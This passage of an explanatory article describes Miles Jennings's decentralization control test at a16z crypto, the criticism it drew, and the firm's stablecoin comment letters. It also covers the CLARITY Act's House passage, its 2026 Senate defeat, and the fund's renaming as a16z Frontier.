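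He described teams that had to ask whether foundation staff could share a Slack channel or a retreat with company employees. He wrote that most foundations take months to set up and cost more than $500,000, and that some end up holding the treasury and the power to upgrade the network. If the legal test were based only on control, the original company could do the work openly. A DUNA could then hire the company on the DAO's behalf and demand money back if the company failed to deliver.

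This differs sharply from the 2022 paper, which treated continued reliance on the founding company as a weakness to outgrow. Jennings acknowledged that a company with shareholders might design upgrades to favor its shares over the token. He also noted that the proposed legislation gave token holders no enforceable right to the company's work and did not require the company to act in their interests. He suggested contracts, shared revenue and limits on when insiders can sell. These could help, but a DAO would have to be organized enough to negotiate them, and small holders would have to rely on the negotiators.

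### Criticism

The March letter presents the control test's seven criteria as objective and says that anyone in the market should be able to check them in a system's source code. The code can show some of these things, such as whether an administrator is able to block an account, but not whether two large wallets belong to the same person. The letter calls the criteria a starting point that needs "further legal precision".

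John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, saw no need for a new test, according to CryptoSlate's *SEC holds first crypto roundtable to reassess regulatory framework*. He and Jennings were among the 11 panelists at the March 2025 roundtable. Stark said at the event that securities regulation was meant to be broad enough to cover orange groves, ostrich farms and crypto "yield farms," CoinDesk (2025) reported. The letter partly supports this view, praising Howey's flexibility and warning that issuers would avoid signing a formal contract if the test required one. But it also argues that an unlimited Howey test could reach Nike shoes and Tesla cars. This argument is not very persuasive, because most people buy shoes to wear rather than as an investment.

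Stark also said that if much of the crypto market vanished, only speculators would care. In his CoinDesk essay, Jennings had argued that decentralization standards would help protect people from scams and "casino culture". a16z's letter puts memecoins outside securities law, but also describes them as zero-sum and highly open to manipulation. The control test would therefore do little about the tokens that best fit Stark's complaint.

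The legal scholar Angela Walch objects to the term "decentralized", arguing that it hides the power some people have. *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (2024), the text of a Berkeley talk published on DSHR's Blog, examines why so many systems that were supposed to be decentralized end up centralized. Jennings accepts much of this criticism. He has compared centralization to gravity and complained of "decentralization theater", and he proposes rewarding projects that give up specific, checkable powers. That is better than taking a project's word that it is decentralized, but it is less good at detecting informal power, such as that of a founder whose proposals voters always approve.

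Critics also point to a16z's own token holdings and votes, such as those in Uniswap. The firm's general answer to concentrated voting power, given in the 2022 paper, is to give the community significant control and to spread power through delegate programs, in which large holders lend their votes to others. Delegation helps only as long as the holder does not take the votes back. Under the letter's criteria, a big investor would count as controlling a protocol only if it had enough votes to change the rules.

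Andreessen Horowitz stands to gain financially from the rules it proposes. In the March letter, it told the SEC that it had more than $7.6 billion in committed capital for crypto funds, and it named UNI, the token of a protocol in which it had invested, as an example of a network token. Tokens the public can trade freely are easier for an investor to sell and probably worth more. Some of the proposals would restrict the firm, since the limits on insiders' sales would apply to investors too, but a lock-up with a clear end is better for a fund than years of legal doubt. In the CoinDesk essay, Jennings predicted resistance from people in the industry "looking to advance their own agendas and gains". The author note named his employer, but he did not discuss in the essay what a16z had to gain.

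## Head of policy in Washington, 2025 to 2026

Jennings became a16z crypto's head of policy on 18 March 2025, five days after the date on the firm's control-test letter to the SEC. Dixon wrote that Jennings had been "shaping our policy views" since 2021, according to CryptoRank's *Leadership transition at a16z Crypto with Miles Jennings named head of policy* (2025). The job was open because President Donald Trump had picked his predecessor, Brian Quintenz, to chair the CFTC, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plans to Pick Quintenz as Derivatives Regulator Head* (2025) reported in February.

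Before joining the fund, Quintenz was a CFTC commissioner from 2017 to 2021, and during his term the agency approved the first regulated American futures on bitcoin and ether, according to Catenaa's *a16z Crypto appoint Miles Jennings as its new head of policy* (2025). He took over the fund's policy team full-time in December 2022. His biography on the firm's website, a16z's *Brian Quintenz*, describes the job as helping to "translate between the crypto and policy communities."

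Jennings came from private practice, and he remained general counsel while serving as head of policy. The two jobs fit together well, since a general counsel learns which rules hinder the fund's companies and a head of policy can ask for different ones. But a general counsel's professional duty is to the client, so it makes sense to read his policy papers as a lawyer's case for the fund, even where the reasoning is good.

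He was one of several people at a16z who worked on government matters. Jai Ramaswamy, who had joined him in signing the 2022 objection to the SEC's exchange proposal, was chief legal officer for the whole firm. Collin McCune ran government affairs, Michele Korver worked on regulation for the crypto fund, and Matt Perault led AI policy.

The White House dropped Quintenz as its nominee for CFTC chair at the end of September 2025, after weeks of speculation about his stalled candidacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Is Pulling Quintenz's Nomination for CFTC Chair* (2025). He said he looked forward to returning to the private sector, and Jennings kept the policy post. If the Senate had confirmed Quintenz and passed the CLARITY Act, the fund's former head of policy would have run the agency with most of the authority over crypto markets.

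### The case to the SEC

Representatives of a16z met the SEC's crypto task force on 5 February 2025, six weeks before the appointment. The SEC memo on the meeting does not name them, so it is unclear whether Jennings attended. The firm supplied an agenda and several papers, including an essay by Jennings.

Scott Walker, a16z's chief compliance officer, and William Hinman wrote a companion paper on changes the SEC could make without waiting for Congress. They wanted to let crypto projects raise up to $75 million through crowdfunding, in which a company sells securities to the public online without a full registration. They also wanted to let ordinary stockbrokers deal in crypto assets, whether or not those assets were securities.

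Jennings's approach leaves nobody to publish information about a token whose network nobody controls. To address this, Walker and Hinman proposed letting a regulated trading platform list such a token if the platform could give investors accurate, current information. However, the platform may not know the developers' plans, and if it earns fees on every trade, it has a reason to be lenient about what it lists.

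Jennings's essay, *Why decentralization matters, and needs incentives*, was a more general argument for readers who do not care about crypto. He admitted that centralization works, since a single leader, or a pair like Steve Jobs and Jony Ive at Apple, can decide quickly and sometimes make a better product. But he objected that users of large platforms help create the platforms' value and have no vote on how the owners run them. He thought antitrust law was a poor remedy because it often leads to rules that only the incumbents can afford to follow. He argued that blockchains finally made it practical for large groups to run a service together.

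His evidence for that last claim is mixed. He cited crypto's total market value of more than $3 trillion, but this mostly reflects what people will pay for tokens, and many buyers hope to resell them at a higher price. His estimate of 30 to 60 million real monthly users is more relevant, though the top of the range is twice the bottom. The best example is Ethereum, whose scattered developers and operators have made major changes to the network without stopping it.

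Jennings did take part in the SEC's crypto roundtable with Stark, held on 21 March 2025, three days after his appointment.

### The stablecoin letters

One of the two crypto bills before Congress when Jennings took the job, the GENIUS Act, became law in July 2025. It covers payment stablecoins, which a company issues, backs with reserves in ordinary currency and must buy back at face value on demand. Federal agencies then had to write rules to implement the law, and a16z, which had invested in stablecoin issuers, sent them long comment letters. Jennings was presumably involved as head of policy, but the letters set out the firm's positions and are not evidence of his personal views.

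The firm wrote to the Treasury on 4 November 2025 asking it to exempt decentralized stablecoins from the new rules, according to The Block's *A16z urges US Treasury to exempt decentralized stablecoins from GENIUS Act oversight*. These tokens also aim to be worth a dollar, but software issues them against other tokens, such as ether, that users lock up as collateral. The request follows from Jennings's distinction between apps and protocols, but the absence of a company does not make the tokens safe, because they can fall below a dollar if the collateral loses value quickly enough.

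On 1 May 2026 a16z (2026) sent a longer letter to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. In it, a16z commented on eight parts of the OCC's proposed rules. Its most detailed objection concerned "white-label" stablecoins, which a licensed issuer creates and manages for another business to offer under its own brand. The OCC had proposed limiting each issuer to one brand so that trouble with one stablecoin would not spread to others.

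The firm wanted the OCC to let one issuer run several brands if it kept each brand's reserves in separate, clearly labeled accounts and published a monthly report on each. Forming a new company for every brand would mean more tax filings, bank accounts and annual examinations. a16z also pointed out that bankruptcy courts sometimes ignore the boundaries between related companies and pool their assets, although it conceded in a footnote that the cases it cited did not involve stablecoins.

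Separate accounts would deal with the risk of mixed-up reserves at lower cost than separate companies, but they would do less to protect holders if the issuer failed. If losses on one brand bankrupted the company, holders of its other stablecoins might have to wait for a court to release their money, even if their own reserves were intact. Separate companies would give them some protection against that.

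The letter's other main objection was to how the OCC proposed to enforce the GENIUS Act's ban on interest. The Act forbids an issuer to pay people interest for holding its stablecoin, but the issuer earns interest on the reserves and may share that income with a partner, such as an exchange, which can then pay its customers a "reward." The OCC proposed to presume that certain arrangements of this kind broke the ban unless the issuer showed otherwise. a16z asked the OCC to drop the presumption, or at least to exempt ordinary revenue-sharing contracts. It argued that Congress had restricted only issuers, and that the OCC had not said what evidence would rebut the presumption.

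The second complaint is fair, since a company should know how it can rebut a presumption against it. The first is a plausible reading of the words, but it would make the ban easy to avoid. A customer who receives interest through an exchange gets much the same benefit as one who receives it from the issuer. a16z would have limited enforcement to issuers that expressly evaded the ban through relationships or third parties they controlled. That would leave out many commercial partnerships.

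The firm also asked for reserve rules suited to different kinds of issuer, and opposed fixed deadlines for paying out holders who want their dollars back. A deadline can force an issuer to sell assets at a loss during a panic, but without one, holders have less assurance of being paid. But a16z called the proposed minimum capital for new issuers reasonable.

On 2 June, a16z (2026) asked the Treasury to limit how far state rules for stablecoin issuers could differ from federal ones. The GENIUS Act lets a state supervise some issuers if a federal committee agrees unanimously that the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal framework. The Treasury had proposed giving states discretion over some requirements. a16z wanted the Act's definitions and nearly all of its main requirements for issuers to be the same everywhere, while states would keep their powers over licensing, supervision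 and consumer protection.

The practical case for this is good, because a stablecoin subject to 50 sets of reserve rules would be hard to use across the country. But a16z wanted state requirements to be neither weaker nor stricter than the federal ones, though it acknowledged in the same letter that the Act expects states to "meet or exceed" some of them. It argued that stricter state rules would still have to be substantially similar to the federal ones. This narrow reading would prevent a state from asking more of issuers even where it thought the federal rules were too weak.

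Uniform definitions would also protect the groups that Jennings had long wanted to keep outside financial regulation. The Act's definition of a digital asset service provider leaves out blockchain protocols, the operators who validate transactions, and the developers of software that never holds customers' money, and a16z did not want any state to include them.

### The CLARITY Act in the House and Senate

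The GENIUS Act did not cover most of the crypto market. Dixon wrote in *It's time to pass the CLARITY Act* that stablecoins made up less than 15% of crypto by value, and that rules for the networks they run on depended on the CLARITY Act. That bill mattered more to Jennings's work because it would have put a version of the control test into federal law.

Conservative Republicans nearly stalled the bill in the House of Representatives over a separate issue, their demand for an explicit ban on a digital dollar issued by the central bank. On 15 July 2025 a procedural motion failed by 196 votes to 223. Trump met the holdouts the next day, and the House then approved the motion by 217 to 212 after a nine-hour session, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Decentralization Era Takes Shape as CLARITY Act Advances*. The bill itself passed by 294 to 134. a16z crypto's *What builders need to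 know about the CLARITY Act* reports that 78 Democrats voted for it, up from 71 for a similar bill in 2024.

The Senate Banking Committee then had to approve the securities part of the bill, and the Agriculture Committee the commodities part. Meanwhile, the banks had become opponents because of the GENIUS Act. They feared that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins if exchanges could pay rewards on stablecoin holdings, and they asked Congress to close what they called a loophole.

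The Banking Committee's draft of January 2026 barred most payments made just for holding a stablecoin, but allowed some rewards, such as those in loyalty programs. Senators Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed an amendment with tighter limits. The day before the committee's session, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, withdrew his support for the bill. Coinbase's stablecoin revenue was $355 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly a fifth of its total revenue, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Why Coinbase split with Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto industry*. The committee postponed its vote, though a lobbyist and the head of a trade association told Schwartz that the committee may simply have lacked the votes.

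a16z crypto, which had invested in Coinbase, publicly took the other side. "Now is the time to move the Clarity Act forward," Dixon posted. The choice makes sense for a fund with stakes in many networks, which had more to gain from a general law on tokens than to lose from limits on one kind of reward. The firm did not give up on rewards, as its May letter to the OCC shows, but it would not hold up the bill for them.

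By late March, lawmakers were showing draft compromise language on the subject to banks and crypto companies and got mixed reactions, according to Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2026) in *CFTC Launches Innovation Task Force, Crypto Czar Role Transitions*. The Agriculture Committee approved its part of the bill in January, and the Banking Committee approved its part on 14 May with votes from both parties.

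In its article on the May vote, a16z crypto made an argument close to the one in Jennings's papers. Company law is designed for organizations where a manager is in control and will stay there, so applying it to a network pushes the network into becoming a company. The fund's example was a $100 taxi ride booked through an app, where the driver receives only a fraction of the fare. A network with no owner could leave more for drivers and passengers. That is possible, but the bill could only make such networks easier to launch, not ensure that drivers, rather than early investors, would hold most of the tokens.

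In arguing for the bill, Dixon conceded that it was imperfect and that the industry had made significant compromises, but he also claimed that crypto had "no consumer protections." The fund's article more accurately described a patchwork of regulations that agencies applied inconsistently. The federal government could not have brought its fraud cases against crypto companies if customers had no protection at all.

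Jennings's role is hard to separate from the firm's. The bill used ideas he had promoted for years, and he ran the fund's policy work throughout, but Dixon made the best-known public statements and a16z's letters set out a common position.

### Defeat in the Senate

The full Senate voted on 15 September 2026 on whether to take up the bill. The motion needed 60 votes and got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats voted no, along with four Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026), although the bill had drawn Democratic support in the House a year earlier. Even with those four Republicans' votes, the motion would have been seven short.

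Opponents thought the bill, by then more than 600 pages long, was too lenient on the industry. They particularly objected to giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, which is far smaller than the SEC (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Industry executives denied choosing the CFTC to escape scrutiny. Democrats also cited ethics concerns and the president's own crypto fortune (Wheatley, *Democrats vote down crypto's Clarity Act, citing ethics concerns*, 2026).

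Jennings's work did little to address the ethics objection, because a senator could accept the control test in full and still refuse to pass a law that might enrich the president who signed it. The complaint about the CFTC is closer to his subject, since the test would help decide which tokens left the SEC's supervision. But an exact definition would not reassure someone who thinks the CFTC is too weak.

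Two days after the vote, the founder of the exchange Crypto.com called it a significant setback but claimed in Fortune that the industry had "already won" (Marszalek (2026), *Crypto.com founder*). The claim has some merit, since the SEC had become much friendlier to crypto under its new chair, Paul Atkins. But NPR pointed out that crypto regulation can change with control of the White House. Founders who give up control of a network over several years, as Jennings advises, need to know that the rules will be the same when they finish, which a friendly regulator cannot guarantee.

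### a16z Frontier and AI

The fund widened its business five weeks after the defeat. In the post that renamed it a16z Frontier, Dixon wrote that advances in AI would lead to new devices, including machines that can perceive and act in the physical world, and to networks where AI agents trade with one another. He expected blockchains to handle payments between machines. He also said the fund's staff would keep helping its companies with regulation. Those companies could now include start-ups whose legal problems have nothing to do with tokens.

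The most recent source confirming Jennings's joint title is a16z crypto's page on him from May 2026, five months before the name change. The duties it listed did not include AI or robotics.

In his essay for the SEC, dated 13 February 2025, Jennings had listed control of AI tools among the issues he thought were really about decentralization. He said these tools help people but can also produce bots and deepfakes. His point was about concentrated power, and he did not propose any rules for AI there. a16z crypto developed a similar point in May 2026, warning that a few companies could decide how AI-shaped digital systems behave and who benefits from them. The fund's answer was decentralized blockchain networks, which would spread control over the infrastructure but would not by themselves change who owns or trains the AI models that run on it.
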